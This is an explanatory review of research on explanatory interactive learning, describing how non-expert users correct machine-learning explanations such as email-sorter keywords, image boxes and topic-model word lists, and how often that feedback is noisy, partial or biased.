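# Learning from noisy, incremental and partial user feedback on model explanations

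## What does it mean to correct a model's explanation?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns from examples how to make predictions, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some of these systems also display an *explanation* of why they made a particular prediction, such as the words that counted most when the system chose a folder for an email. A person who sees the explanation can correct it as well as the prediction, and the system can use both corrections to change how it predicts. Corrections to the explanation are called *explanatory feedback*. Most people who give this feedback know their own email or subject but little about machine learning. Their corrections come a few at a time, cover only part of what is wrong and are sometimes mistaken. Research in this field is largely about how a system can still use them to improve.

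### Labels, features and shortcuts

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) uses an email sorter to show how the learning works. Alice, an engineer, has a folder for her project group, one for an office sports pool and one for each colleague she often works with. She wants a message from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey, to the project folder if it concerns the project, and otherwise to the folder named Bob.

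To train a sorter for her, a program takes messages that Alice has already filed. The folder is the message's *label*. Each piece of the message that the program can use, such as a word or the sender's name, is a *feature*. In one of the sorters that Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, used in 2007, training produces a weight w_jk for every feature j and every folder k, and the score of a folder is the sum

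score(k) = Σ_j w_jk · x_j

where x_j is 1 if the message contains feature j and 0 if it does not. The sorter picks the folder with the highest score.

This procedure can learn weights that don't make sense. Suppose Alice's project group meets on Mondays. Its messages often mention Monday, so "Monday" gets a high weight for the project folder. This works well until Bob proposes a hockey game on a Monday, and the sorter may put his message in the project folder. "Monday" is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but not for a valid reason.

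The standard example of a shortcut is a classifier that relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cause of its predictions. After the students also saw which parts of each picture drove the prediction, three trusted it and 25 named snow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy, relates shortcuts to spurious correlations in the data and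 notes that such a correlation can be perfect, as it was in those 20 photographs.

Ordinary testing often misses a shortcut because developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as its training data, where the shortcut still works. Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of the held-back posts right, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. On web pages split evenly between the same two subjects, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning then improved it by marking words for deletion, in three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each. This was a favourable case, since anyone can see that "Host" is no evidence of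 atheism, but it shows that a layperson's corrections can help.

### What the user sees

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, divide the explanations that such systems display into four kinds. For a message from Bob that the sorter has wrongly put in the project folder, they might look like this:

- An *attribution* scores each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. Alice would see "Monday" highlighted strongly and "hockey" faintly.
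- A rule is a condition that leads to a particular answer. Alice would read "if the message contains 'Monday', put it in Project", which also tells her what will happen to other messages.
- A similar example is an item from the training data that did much to produce the prediction. Alice would see last week's agenda for the project meeting next to Bob's message, with the words they share.
- A *concept* is a property people can name, which the model predicts first and then reasons from. Alice would see that the sorter had marked the message as "arranges a meeting" and "about work", and had chosen the folder from those two properties.

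Researchers began using concepts in explanations partly because highlighting can be ambiguous. Teso and colleagues point out that if an attribution highlights a red sports car, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on its being a car, a sports car or red. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models that predict named properties from an x-ray, such as the presence of a bone spur, and then predict the severity of arthritis from those properties alone. A doctor can overwrite a wrong property and see the predicted severity change. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes such intervention as a core advantage of these models. By itself, though, an intervention corrects one prediction without changing the model, whereas explanatory feedback is meant to change later predictions too.

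For a sorter that adds up weights, the explanation can simply list the largest ones. A neural network has no such list, so LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction without looking inside the model. It makes many variants of Bob's message with some words missing, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, giving the most influence to the variants closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Because they are an approximation, they can vary in *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the prediction. If an explanation is unfaithful, a fault that Alice spots in it may come from the explanation method and not from the model. Teso and colleagues warn that correcting such a fault wastes her effort and gives the learner no information.

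### The loop

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced the name *explanatory interactive learning* for a repeated exchange between a learner and a user. It builds on active learning, an older technique in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about so that it needs fewer labels. For Alice's sorter, one round goes as follows.

1. The program picks a message without a label, typically one whose folder it can predict only with low confidence.
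2. It predicts a folder.
3. It computes an explanation, say the five words that weighed most.
4. Alice looks at the message, the folder and the explanation together, and corrects what she thinks is wrong.
5. The program adds her corrections to its training data and retrains.

The rounds continue until the budget of questions runs out or the model is good enough. At step 4, Alice does nothing if the folder and the explanation are both right. If the folder is wrong, she supplies the right one, and Teso and Kersting's own program, CAIPI, requires nothing more of her. Their scheme extends active learning to the case where the folder is right but the explanation is wrong, as when the sorter files a project message correctly, but because of the word "Monday". Confirming the folder would only reinforce the mistake, so the program prompts Alice to mark the words that should not have counted. Teso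 and Kersting expect her answer to be "slightly improved—but not necessarily optimal".

EluciDebug, an email prototype by Kulesza and colleagues, instead lets the user choose which messages to correct. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes another version, in which the user works through a batch of items, called a debugging session, before a single update changes the model.

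### "Wrong folder", and "ignore the word Monday"

A small calculation shows what the second kind of correction adds. Bob writes "Hockey on Monday?", and the sorter has these weights (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Project | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| from Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "hockey" | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| "Monday" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Score | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The learner files the message under Project, and Alice corrects it by moving the message to Sports. The learner now has one more sports message, with three features that could each be the reason it belongs there. Typically the learner raises the sports weight of all three a little, including that of Bob's name, so Bob's next message about the project becomes slightly more likely to be filed under Sports. More examples would eventually resolve the ambiguity, but, as Kulesza and colleagues note, the hockey season may be over by the time Alice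 has enough mail from Bob.

If Alice adds "and ignore the word Monday", and the sorter applies this correction, the bottom row of weights drops out. Project then scores 0.5 and Sports scores 2.0, so the message moves for a reason that Alice would accept. The same correction applies to every other message that contains the word, past and future. This makes explanatory feedback attractive, but it also makes a bad correction more harmful than a wrong label, which misplaces one message and slightly changes some weights. If Alice removes a word that was helping the sorter, it gets worse at sorting every message that depended on that word.

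### Four properties of the feedback

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed online workers a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000, with a bar for the weight of each feature, and invited comments on its reasoning. When participants commented on the weights, they mentioned one to four features, with a median of one. Ghai and colleagues concluded that natural feedback on explanations is incremental, incomplete, imprecise and heterogeneous, and that it can be "noisy and frail" compared with plain labels. The study was small and used a simple model, so it is better evidence that these traits exist than of how common they are.

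Feedback is *noisy* when it is sometimes wrong, by chance or through systematic bias. Alice may click on "hockey" when aiming for "Monday". Or she may strike out colleagues' names wherever she sees them because she feels names shouldn't matter, even though the name matters a great deal for the folder named Bob. More clicks from Alice would average out the slips but not the bias.

*Partial* feedback corrects only some of an explanation's errors and leaves the rest unmarked. Suppose that "Monday" and "room" both pushed Bob's hockey message towards Project. Alice strikes out "Monday", sees the message move, and stops without considering "room". A learner that treats the missing mark as approval draws a false conclusion from correct feedback.

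*Incremental* feedback arrives in small pieces over time, each of which may improve the model only slightly. Alice strikes out "Monday" today, adds "puck" to the sports folder on Thursday and lowers "deadline" the week after, and each change affects at most a handful of messages. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) also call a model update incremental if it does not change the model drastically. They consider such updates an advantage because users can see the effect of each small step and adapt the next one.

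*Heterogeneous* feedback differs in form, detail or content between people or over time. Alice strikes out single words, while a colleague with the same sorter types "anything about the pool is Sports unless my boss sent it". People's feedback can also conflict. Ghai and colleagues give the example of people who disagree on whether a demographic feature is fair to use at all. Some comments are sensible but vague. One participant wanted marital status "weighted somewhat less" but didn't say how much less.

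### End users and experts

Designers have long put human knowledge into learning systems. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that build prior knowledge into training in forms such as algebraic equations, logic rules and simulation results. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) describes how an end user's feedback differs from this. Usually, a domain expert supplies the knowledge, and the algorithm's designer encodes it before anyone uses the system. An end user such as Alice corrects a system that is already running, to suit preferences the designer could not have known. She is not a machine learning expert, so she needs a way to express the correction without understanding the algorithm. She is also waiting for the result, so the system has to retrain quickly and respond visibly, or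 she will stop correcting it.

The expert route leaves more room for checking feedback. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures, met biochemists to hear their criticisms, carefully adjusted the settings and brought new groupings to the next meeting. The process was so slow that the practitioners went on to build interactive tools instead, but in each round a specialist handled the criticism before it affected the model, which nobody does for Alice. Assumptions about feedback quality differ accordingly. Teso and colleagues observe that methods for experts who edit a model typically assume high-quality feedback and use it to constrain the model, while methods that learn from scratch through interaction have to allow for imperfect feedback.

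*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) argues that users should make some corrections themselves, because the specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot repair a separate model for every user, and only the user can judge whether her own model is right. This argument seems correct for personal systems, but it is weaker for a medical classifier, because a user can be wrong about facts concerning the patient.

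### From email folders to any classifier

Asking people about features dates back at least to a 1990 proposal by Croft and Das, which *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) cites as an early case. In 2007 Stumpf and colleagues at Oregon State University showed students printed explanations of an email sorter's choices and let them respond however they liked. Their 2009 paper tested ways of feeding such responses to learning algorithms. In 2010 Kulesza and colleagues used the name *explanatory debugging* for a two-way exchange in which the program explains its decisions and the user explains where they went wrong. They objected that users could "scold" a spam filter for a mistake but could not tell it why it was wrong. They tried the exchange on software that labels passages in research transcripts, and in 2015 EluciDebug applied it to email-style messages. These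 systems used simple models whose weights a user could see and change. In 2016 LIME made it possible to explain any classifier's predictions, and two years later Teso and Kersting used it to extend the exchange to models that nobody can adjust by hand.

By 2022, Teso and colleagues had tabulated more than twenty methods for learning from explanatory feedback. They noted that many recent studies had relied on *simulated users*, programs that stand in for a person in an experiment. Real corrections are bound to contain errors, particularly when they come from non-experts, and these errors can do harm in more ways than wrong labels can, because an explanation can convey much more than a label. Guiding the people who give feedback cannot prevent all of these errors, so Teso and colleagues called for learning algorithms that are robust to noisy explanatory feedback.

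## What do non-expert users say when they can correct an explanation freely?

A simulated user can give only the kinds of correction that its programmer thought of. The students in the 2007 email study by Stumpf and colleagues had no such limits. They used pens and printed emails, which they could spread out on a large table. Ten years later, people correcting a quite different kind of model made much the same requests.

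### Thirteen students and 122 emails

The emails came from one employee of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. The employee had filed them in four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. The 13 participants were undergraduate and graduate students who used computers but had no background in computer science. Each first read 40 messages that were already filed, to learn how the employee sorted mail. They then worked through three 15-minute blocks, each with a different form of explanation, in random order. For every message, they thought aloud as they decided whether the predicted folder was right, corrected it if necessary and suggested improvements. Stumpf and colleagues used a paper prototype because people criticise a rough prototype more freely than something that looks finished.

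Two standard algorithms made the predictions. Ripper, which learns if-then rules, filed 75% of the messages correctly, and naive Bayes, which in effect adds up word weights as Alice's sorter does, filed 60% correctly. The students saw three forms of explanation:

- The rule-based form printed the rule that had decided the folder, above the other rules. One such rule put a message in Resumé if it came from Toni Graham.
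- The keyword-based form listed up to five words in the message that counted most towards the folder, and up to five that counted most against it.
- The similarity-based form showed the training message whose removal would have lowered the folder's score most, and outlined up to five words that the two messages shared. It opened with "Wow!"

The students most often proposed changes to the explanation or the sorter's reasoning, and these proposals made up 32% of their coded remarks. The algorithm's accuracy did not affect how willing they were to give feedback. Stumpf and colleagues then sorted 331 suggestions and complaints by the change each one called for.

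| Type of suggestion | Number | Share | Example from a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select different features | 175 | 53% | Use Enron News "if it has the keywords 'changes' and 'policy'" |
| Adjust weights | 39 | 12% | "I think that 'payroll' should come before 'year'" |
| Parse or extract differently | 34 | 10% | "Different forms of the same word must be looked at" |
| Combine features | 17 | 5% | "better if it recognized a last and a first name together" |
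| Use relations between messages or people | 14 | 4% | "since it is from the chairman of the company" |
| Other | 52 | 16% | "Having 'points' being the only keyword, I mean that kind of sucks" |

Over half of the feedback was about which words the sorter should use or ignore. Designers can easily support this by letting users add or strike out words on a screen. But some of the rarer suggestions were more inventive. One student proposed that typing errors in the punctuation should count towards Personal and that a reply should go wherever the message it answered had gone, neither of which could be expressed by changing the weight of an existing word.

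### How much of it a learner could use

To apply a user's comment to other messages, a learner may need knowledge that the user took for granted. For example, a program cannot use the comment "Last names would be better indicators" if it cannot recognise a last name. Stumpf and colleagues therefore also sorted the suggestions by the knowledge they relied on.

Knowledge of English accounted for 30% of the students' comments. This category covered anything a program could learn from large collections of text or look up in an existing resource, including last names. Another 36% relied on common sense. For example, one student said that "qualifications" would be a good word for the Resumé folder. Knowledge of the domain, in this case Enron, accounted for 15%. One student wanted the sorter to notice the name of Ken Lay, the company's chief executive. The remaining 19% were mostly too vague to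 show what knowledge they relied on.

Stumpf and colleagues used the two classifications together to estimate how much of the feedback Ripper and naive Bayes could absorb. Choosing different words, changing weights and combining words would all require fairly small changes to the algorithms. Suggestions of these types made up a little over half of the total. Those that needed only knowledge of English accounted for 27%, and those that needed common sense, which would be harder because somebody would have to supply it, accounted for another 24%. The rest called for new research on extracting features, learning from relations and building interfaces through which users could define their own features.

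The estimate depends on the tools available at the time. Any current language model associates "qualifications" with job applications, and most could identify Ken Lay, though not the colleague who runs Alice's sports pool. The share that depended on the domain would probably also be higher if people were correcting their own mail, since these students were sorting a stranger's mail after reading 40 examples of it. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the suggestions would help. When Stumpf and colleagues later built word and weight changes into naive Bayes, one method lowered average accuracy and another raised it.

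### The form of the explanation steers the correction

Students gave the same kinds of feedback on all three forms of explanation, but in different proportions. Keyword explanations prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, compared with the third expected from an even split. A ranked list of words encourages people to re-rank it. Similarity explanations prompted 63% of the suggestions to combine words, perhaps because outlining single words in two messages makes it obvious when half of a name is missing. The 63% figure is less reliable because it represents only about 11 of 17 suggestions.

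Students offered these ideas about similarity explanations even though they understood that type of explanation worst. Nearly everyone could file a new message as the system would when given rule or keyword explanations, but only four of the 13 could with similarity explanations. Only three came close to explaining why the system had filed a message as it did. A person's willingness to correct an explanation is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

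Nine students ranked rules as the easiest form to understand, but six preferred one of the other two forms overall. Several enjoyed the informal "Wow!". One described the similarity explanation as "almost like a conversation" and liked seeing how messages in a folder were related, "rather than just spitting a bunch of rules with no reason behind it". The same objection came up in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which collected written comments on several forms of explanation for loan decisions. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said they were hard to understand and pointed to the missing "reasoning" behind them. Eleven participants found similar examples easy and quick to compare, while 11 complained of too little detail.

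The most confusing element in the Enron study was the second list of keywords, the words that counted against the chosen folder. For a chatty message from a friend, the explanation gave "ill", "love", "better", "things" and "god" as the reasons for choosing Personal ("ill" was apparently "I'll" without its apostrophe). It also stated that the system would be more confident in that choice if "keep", "find", "trader", "book" and "general" were not in the message. To understand this, the reader has to imagine the message without those words and work out how confident the system would be then. Nobody praised the list, and one student asked, "If those words weren't in the message?"

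Stumpf and colleagues suggested either dropping the list or replacing it with words whose absence from the message had made the prediction more confident. Dropping it would make the explanation easier to read but would also hide some mistakes. The friend had written "You will make a good trader", which is no reason to doubt that the message is personal. Users can't object to that mistake if they never see that "trader" counted against the folder. Positive keywords have a milder version of the same problem. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared explanations for spotting fake reviews and found that highlighted words often required more interpretation than explanations in ordinary language did.

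### When the complaint is about the explanation

The student who objected to "points" as the only keyword had found a real fault in the explanation, not in the sorter. Naive Bayes had used all the words in the message, but the similarity explanation outlined only those that had the highest weights and also appeared in the other message. Here there was just one. A learner that treated the complaint as a correction and reduced the weight of "points" would change the model to fix a problem in the display.

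Stumpf and colleagues concluded that any program that incorporates feedback automatically would need a way to determine whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the learning algorithm. The student saw only the explanation and so could not have known which was at fault, but the program can compare what it displayed with what it used. Several other comments under "Other" concern the algorithm itself, such as requests to allow "not" in rules or to abolish the default rule that sent every leftover message to Enron News, and no existing learner could make such changes to itself.

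### What people can explain

Even when the display is accurate, the person correcting it may be answering a different question from the one the learner needs answered. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, reviewed the explanations that language researchers collect from people and found three kinds under the one name:

- Evidence points to the relevant part of the text.
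- A procedure is a rule that anyone could apply, such as checking whether the words "and his wife" stand between two names to decide whether the people are married.
- A proximal mechanism describes how the text leads to the answer, for example that "it" refers to an album and the date that follows is the date of its release.

The Enron feedback includes evidence, procedures and mechanisms. Circling "payroll" is evidence, filing a reply with the message it answers is a procedure, and "since it is from the chairman" is the beginning of a mechanism. Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain anything, because it doesn't show how the words lead to the label. By that standard, evidence, the most common form of feedback, conveys the least of the person's reasoning.

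The wording of the request also affects what an unmarked word means. Tan compares two projects in which people highlighted words in reviews. One asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked for all words that reflected the sentiment. An unmarked word may still be relevant under the first instruction, but under the second, leaving it unmarked implies that it is irrelevant, at least if the annotator was thorough. Some labels also leave people with nothing to mark. For example, a comment is inoffensive because it contains no words that attack someone. Alice would have the same problem if she had to mark the words that show a message is not about hockey.

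Tan also doubts that people can always give the explanation they are asked for. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People can also be badly wrong about their own mental processes. In studies of admission decisions, for example, people gave legitimate-sounding reasons for choices that race had influenced. And everyday explanations leave out steps. In one collection, a person asked to explain why "Men are attending a festival" follows from a sentence about men in green hats at a gay pride festival wrote only that the men are attending the festival.

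Tan's paper is a critical review with no new experiment, and it deals mainly with people explaining labels rather than correcting a model. Correcting may well be easier, since the user has something to react to. But Alice can only correct the sorter's reasons by comparing them with her own, which she may not fully know.

### Correcting topics in the news

A topic model is a program that searches a collection of documents for words that tend to occur together, without needing labels. It produces a set of topics, each displayed as a list of words with the documents that fit it best. These lists show a layperson what the model has learned in a form they can correct, though they do not explain a single prediction as Alice's highlighted words do.

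In *The Human Touch*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017) interviewed ten people with no knowledge of topic models, showing them 20 topics from 7,156 *New York Times* articles and asking how to improve each one. The participants made 140 suggestions. The most common was adding words (57, with at least one from every participant), followed by removing words (25), reordering words (16), removing documents (15) and splitting a topic in two (9). The rest included joining "white" and "house" into a phrase and merging "book" with "books".

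These proportions are close to those in the Enron study. Adding, removing and replacing words made up 61% of the suggestions, compared with 53% for selecting different features in the Enron study. Changing the order of words, which is how a layperson adjusts weights, made up 11%, compared with 12%. The categories don't match exactly and both groups were small, but most free feedback on word-based explanations will probably be about which words belong.

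In the interviews, one participant wanted to remove articles about Senator Dodd from a topic and expected this to work "like a Boolean search", so that it would also catch articles that were not on the screen. Deleting only the visible articles would follow the instruction literally but not do what the participant wanted. Other edits were based on misreadings. Three people thought "mr" and "jan" in the list for an art topic referred to a Mr. Jan, but "jan" stood for January. Lee and colleagues warn that such corrections take a topic further from its original meaning.

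Some edits did not correct errors. For example, two participants removed "football" and "giants" from a sports topic, although the words were accurate, because they wanted the topic to be about sport in general. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes such edits from correcting an objective error, because they bring the model closer to the user's own way of thinking and there may be no single right answer. Most of the free feedback described here comes from subjective tasks like this one. People might well comment differently on tasks with objective answers, such as judging x-rays.

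### From free comments to buttons

Lee and colleagues next turned the most popular requests into six controls and gave them to 90 online workers, who edited 270 topics. Adding words, the most common request in the interviews, dropped to fourth place with about two uses per topic, while removing words and removing documents averaged more than five each. Adding a word takes more effort, because users have to think of it and type it rather than click once, and these workers were paid by the task. Click logs therefore reflect both what people want and how easy each action is.

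Some existing systems asked users to declare that two words must belong to the same topic, or to set numerical weights. Lee and colleagues found no sign that non-experts think in these terms. Their participants wanted to add words to a topic or move them up its list.

None of these edits changed the underlying model, so the workers never found out what their corrections would have done. *Digging into User Control* (Smith-Renner, Kumar et al., 2020) gave 100 online workers topic models that did update. The workers used nine controls to organize about 9,000 complaints to airlines on Twitter for an imaginary blog post, and one of three methods applied each worker's edits. The methods differed in how faithfully they carried out a request. On a scale where 1 means that a word moved exactly as far as the user had asked, changes of word order averaged 0.67 under the best method and 0.06 under the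 worst. People noticed, and one reported that a change of order "did not happen, even though I tried it three times". Users of the least faithful method also spent significantly less time on the task, possibly because they felt ignored.

Of the 95 participants whose answers Smith-Renner and colleagues analysed, 42 disliked waiting for updates, which took an average of 15 to 20 seconds per edit, and 21 disliked the lack of control. Some users found changes that nobody had requested interesting, while others thought they were a fault. According to the dissertation *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, users of a simple text classifier became frustrated when it gave them explanations but no way to respond.

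At the end, 98% of the participants believed they had improved their topic model. Only 42% had, according to an automatic measure of coherence that scores a topic by how often its top words occur together in Wikipedia. *User Ex Machina* (Crisan and Correll, 2021) likewise found that simulated versions of common user actions often lowered the quality of topic models. But the participants were organizing complaints for a blog post, and a topic's words can suit that purpose without often occurring together in Wikipedia. The gap therefore doesn't prove that most participants made their models worse, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' satisfaction as a measure of model quality.

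### What a learner could do with each form

Stumpf and colleagues (2007) considered how Ripper or naive Bayes might incorporate each form of suggestion. The table describes their proposals in plain terms and adds two requests specific to topic models.

| What the person asks for | What a learner could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore this word | Delete the word from the training data | The deletion affects every message that contains the word |
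| Use this word | Start with a prior belief that favours the word, or prefer it when building rules | Somebody must decide how strongly to favour it |
| Count this word more, less or the other way | Constrain the weight, for example to be positive | "More importance" does not specify an amount |
| Read the text differently | Improve the step that turns text into features, for example by treating "book" and "books" as one word | Most suggestions need code of their own |
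| Use these words together | Add the combination as a new feature | A general class, such as any first and last name, is harder to define than one pair |
| Consider who sent it or what it answers | Add features that link messages to one another or to a staff directory | Standard email classifiers looked at one message at a time |
| Change how the algorithm works | Nothing automatic; a developer has to make the change | The request may require a different algorithm |
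| Fix an explanation that looks wrong | Compare the display with what the model used, then correct whichever is at fault | The user's comment does not reveal which one it is |
| Take this document out of the topic | Lower the document's link to the topic and refit the model | The person may also mean similar documents that are not on the screen |
| Delete this topic | Discard all assignments of words to the topic and refit with one topic fewer | Other topics may change as well |

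## How often is this feedback wrong or incomplete?

A learner that faithfully follows users' requests will also follow their mistaken ones, so its designer needs to know how often users are mistaken and in what way. Problems with feedback may come from random slips, systematic bias, omissions or honest disagreement. More feedback averages out random slips, but it makes the learner more confident in mistakes that come from a shared bias. An omission leaves a fault in place even when every correction is right. In an honest disagreement, nobody is wrong. For example, Alice may file a reminder about the pool's entry fee under Sports while a colleague would call it personal, and a sorter that averages their corrections may suit neither.

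Most published error rates mix these faults together, because a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause.

### Students filing a stranger's mail

In the Enron study, Stumpf and colleagues compared the folder each student settled on with the one the mailbox's owner had used. The students disagreed with the sorter on 28% of the messages. They were right on 22% and wrong on 6%.

The 6% is a share of all messages, including those the students left alone, so it understates how often their corrections were wrong. About 21% of the corrections were wrong, or six of every 28. Stumpf and colleagues point out that end-user programmers, people who write programs for their own use, make mistakes in 5 to 20% of their judgements about whether a program's output is right. They expected users of learning systems to introduce a similar amount of noise. The students' error rate is near the bottom of that range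 when measured across all their judgements, and just above the top when measured across only their corrections.

On another 22% of the messages, the students and the sorter both disagreed with the owner. Adding the 6% gives 28%, which fits the students' final accuracy of 71 to 72%. So most of the remaining errors were apparently the sorter's, which the students had not corrected.

Some of these may be honest disagreements. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that the owner knew things the students did not, and may have misfiled some messages. Alice would have the advantage of knowing her own folders, though she could still make mistakes.

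These error rates are for folders. An error rate for the students' 331 suggestions and complaints would be much harder to define, because no answer key lists the words that should count.

### Moving a box onto a blurred face

Pesenti and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task in which the right explanation is known. They recruited 713 people for two online experiments with photographs that each contained one face. Participants believed that a blue box showed which part of the picture had led a classifier to detect the face, but there was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. Of the 40 boxes in the first experiment, 24 enclosed the face exactly, eight covered a quarter of it and eight missed it completely.

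Heavy blurring made the faces harder to find. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or click where it belonged, but could not resize it. Their score was the share of the correct box that their box covered, so 1 meant a perfect placement. The table gives average scores for the first experiment and the second session of the second experiment.

| Images | First experiment (359 people) | Second experiment (354 people) |
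|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Difficult | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Model's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Model's box was wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pesenti and colleagues consider this feedback generally satisfactory. It improved the boxes' average score, which would have been 0.65 in the first experiment if participants had left every box unchanged. Participants raised the average score of the wrong boxes from 0.125 to 0.69, but lowered that of the right ones from 1 to 0.80.

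Whether such feedback helps therefore depends on how good the explanations already are. If people kept improving wrong boxes and spoiling right ones at these rates, accepting every answer would lower the average score once more than about 74% of the model's boxes were right. Users' corrections could improve a model early on and make it worse later, even if the users stayed just as careful.

Most of the damage to correct boxes came from difficult images, where the average was 0.67, compared with 0.92 on easy ones. The instruction to click if the box could be better positioned "even slightly" probably contributed, since moving a perfect box can only make it worse.

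The overall score of 0.76 also depends on the choice of images, half of which were among the easiest in a pilot study and half among the hardest. The scores exclude the 6 to 8% of trials in which participants gave no answer or were still responding when time ran out. The average overlap also doesn't show whether many people were slightly off or a few missed the face completely, which matters because a learner might tolerate small errors but be misled by large ones.

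### First impressions

Pesenti and colleagues designed the experiments to look for order effects, in which the sequence of items changes how people judge them. For example, a user whose first few explanations are all good may stop checking carefully. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third group.

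The groups' average scores were almost identical, at 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. The clearest effect appeared on difficult images with wrong boxes, where participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped with the model's box by 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other groups. Perfect placement would have given 0.125, because some wrong boxes covered part of the face. Seeing errors early made people slightly less likely to follow a bad explanation. Pesenti and colleagues attribute this mainly to the partially wrong boxes, where participants were probably least certain.

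In the second experiment, the three groups first saw sessions in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right. After a five-second pause for a pretend model update, all three groups saw the same second session. In that session they agreed with the model to nearly the same extent (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61), and their average scores were all 0.78. Perhaps people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to explanatory interactive learning.

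An earlier study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), gave more cause for concern. It analysed the answers of 110 students who used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Students who began with rules about objects the tool recognised well made significantly more errors than those who began with rules that exposed its weaknesses, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the easy objects. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors, which is a modest effect.

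Half of the students also saw explanations, including the video segments the tool had relied on and its confidence in each object it detected. The explanations did not significantly reduce their errors. When asked to predict the tool's output for new images, students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but those who had seen explanations were more confident. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap between confidence and understanding. Non-technical users' sense that they understood a model's explanations declined once the researchers examined it. Users may therefore be confident in corrections that are poorly founded.

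### Agreeing with a wrong prediction

Seeing the model's answer can also cause anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a value already seen. Ghai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their 36 workers into three groups of 12, all of which labelled people as earning more or less than $80,000. One group worked without help, another saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction and its explanation.

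Ghai and colleagues found that explanations helped workers who had done well in the practice trials to give better labels, but led those who had done poorly to give worse ones. The weaker workers also agreed with wrong predictions more often than similar workers who saw only the prediction. This is worrying because explanatory feedback is supposed to help people without expert knowledge. The groups were tiny, though, and the increase in agreement with wrong predictions was only just significant. Explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of the models that the workers trained.

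Errors were frequent in all three groups. When the model had just started learning, 62 to 67% of the labels matched the census data. Once it had learned from 200 correct labels, only 54 to 59% did, little better than guessing between two answers. The workers had completed 20 practice trials and could consult a sheet of income statistics. One of the researchers, who knew the data very well, labeled only 75% correctly.

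These figures are low partly because the learner chose the people whose income it was least certain about, and they tended to be hard for humans to judge too. As the model improved, the remaining uncertain cases became harder. An error rate measured on randomly chosen items may therefore underestimate how often feedback is wrong when the learner selects its own questions.

### Why the studies disagree

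The three tasks differ in ways that matter for bias.

| | Pesenti and colleagues | Nourani and colleagues | Ghai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Whether a box enclosed a face | Whether staff followed a rule across 30 videos | Whether a person earned more than $80,000 |
| How they could check | Look at the picture | Search for and watch videos | Compare the profile with income statistics |
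| Who chose the items | The researchers | The participants, through their searches | The learner |
| Whether they could correct the model | Yes, by moving the box | No | Yes, through labels; comments did not change it |

Plausibly, people rely on a model more when its output is harder to check. They can see the evidence in a photograph, even a blurred one. To verify a kitchen rule, they have to watch several videos or trust the search results, and they cannot tell someone's income from a profile at all. Alice's task is only partly easy to check. She can tell in seconds that a message is about hockey, but nothing on the screen shows how much the word "Monday" should count.

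Pesenti and colleagues also had no group that located the faces without seeing a box, so their results don't show how strongly the boxes pulled people's answers toward them. The results do show that the order of good and bad explanations mattered little.

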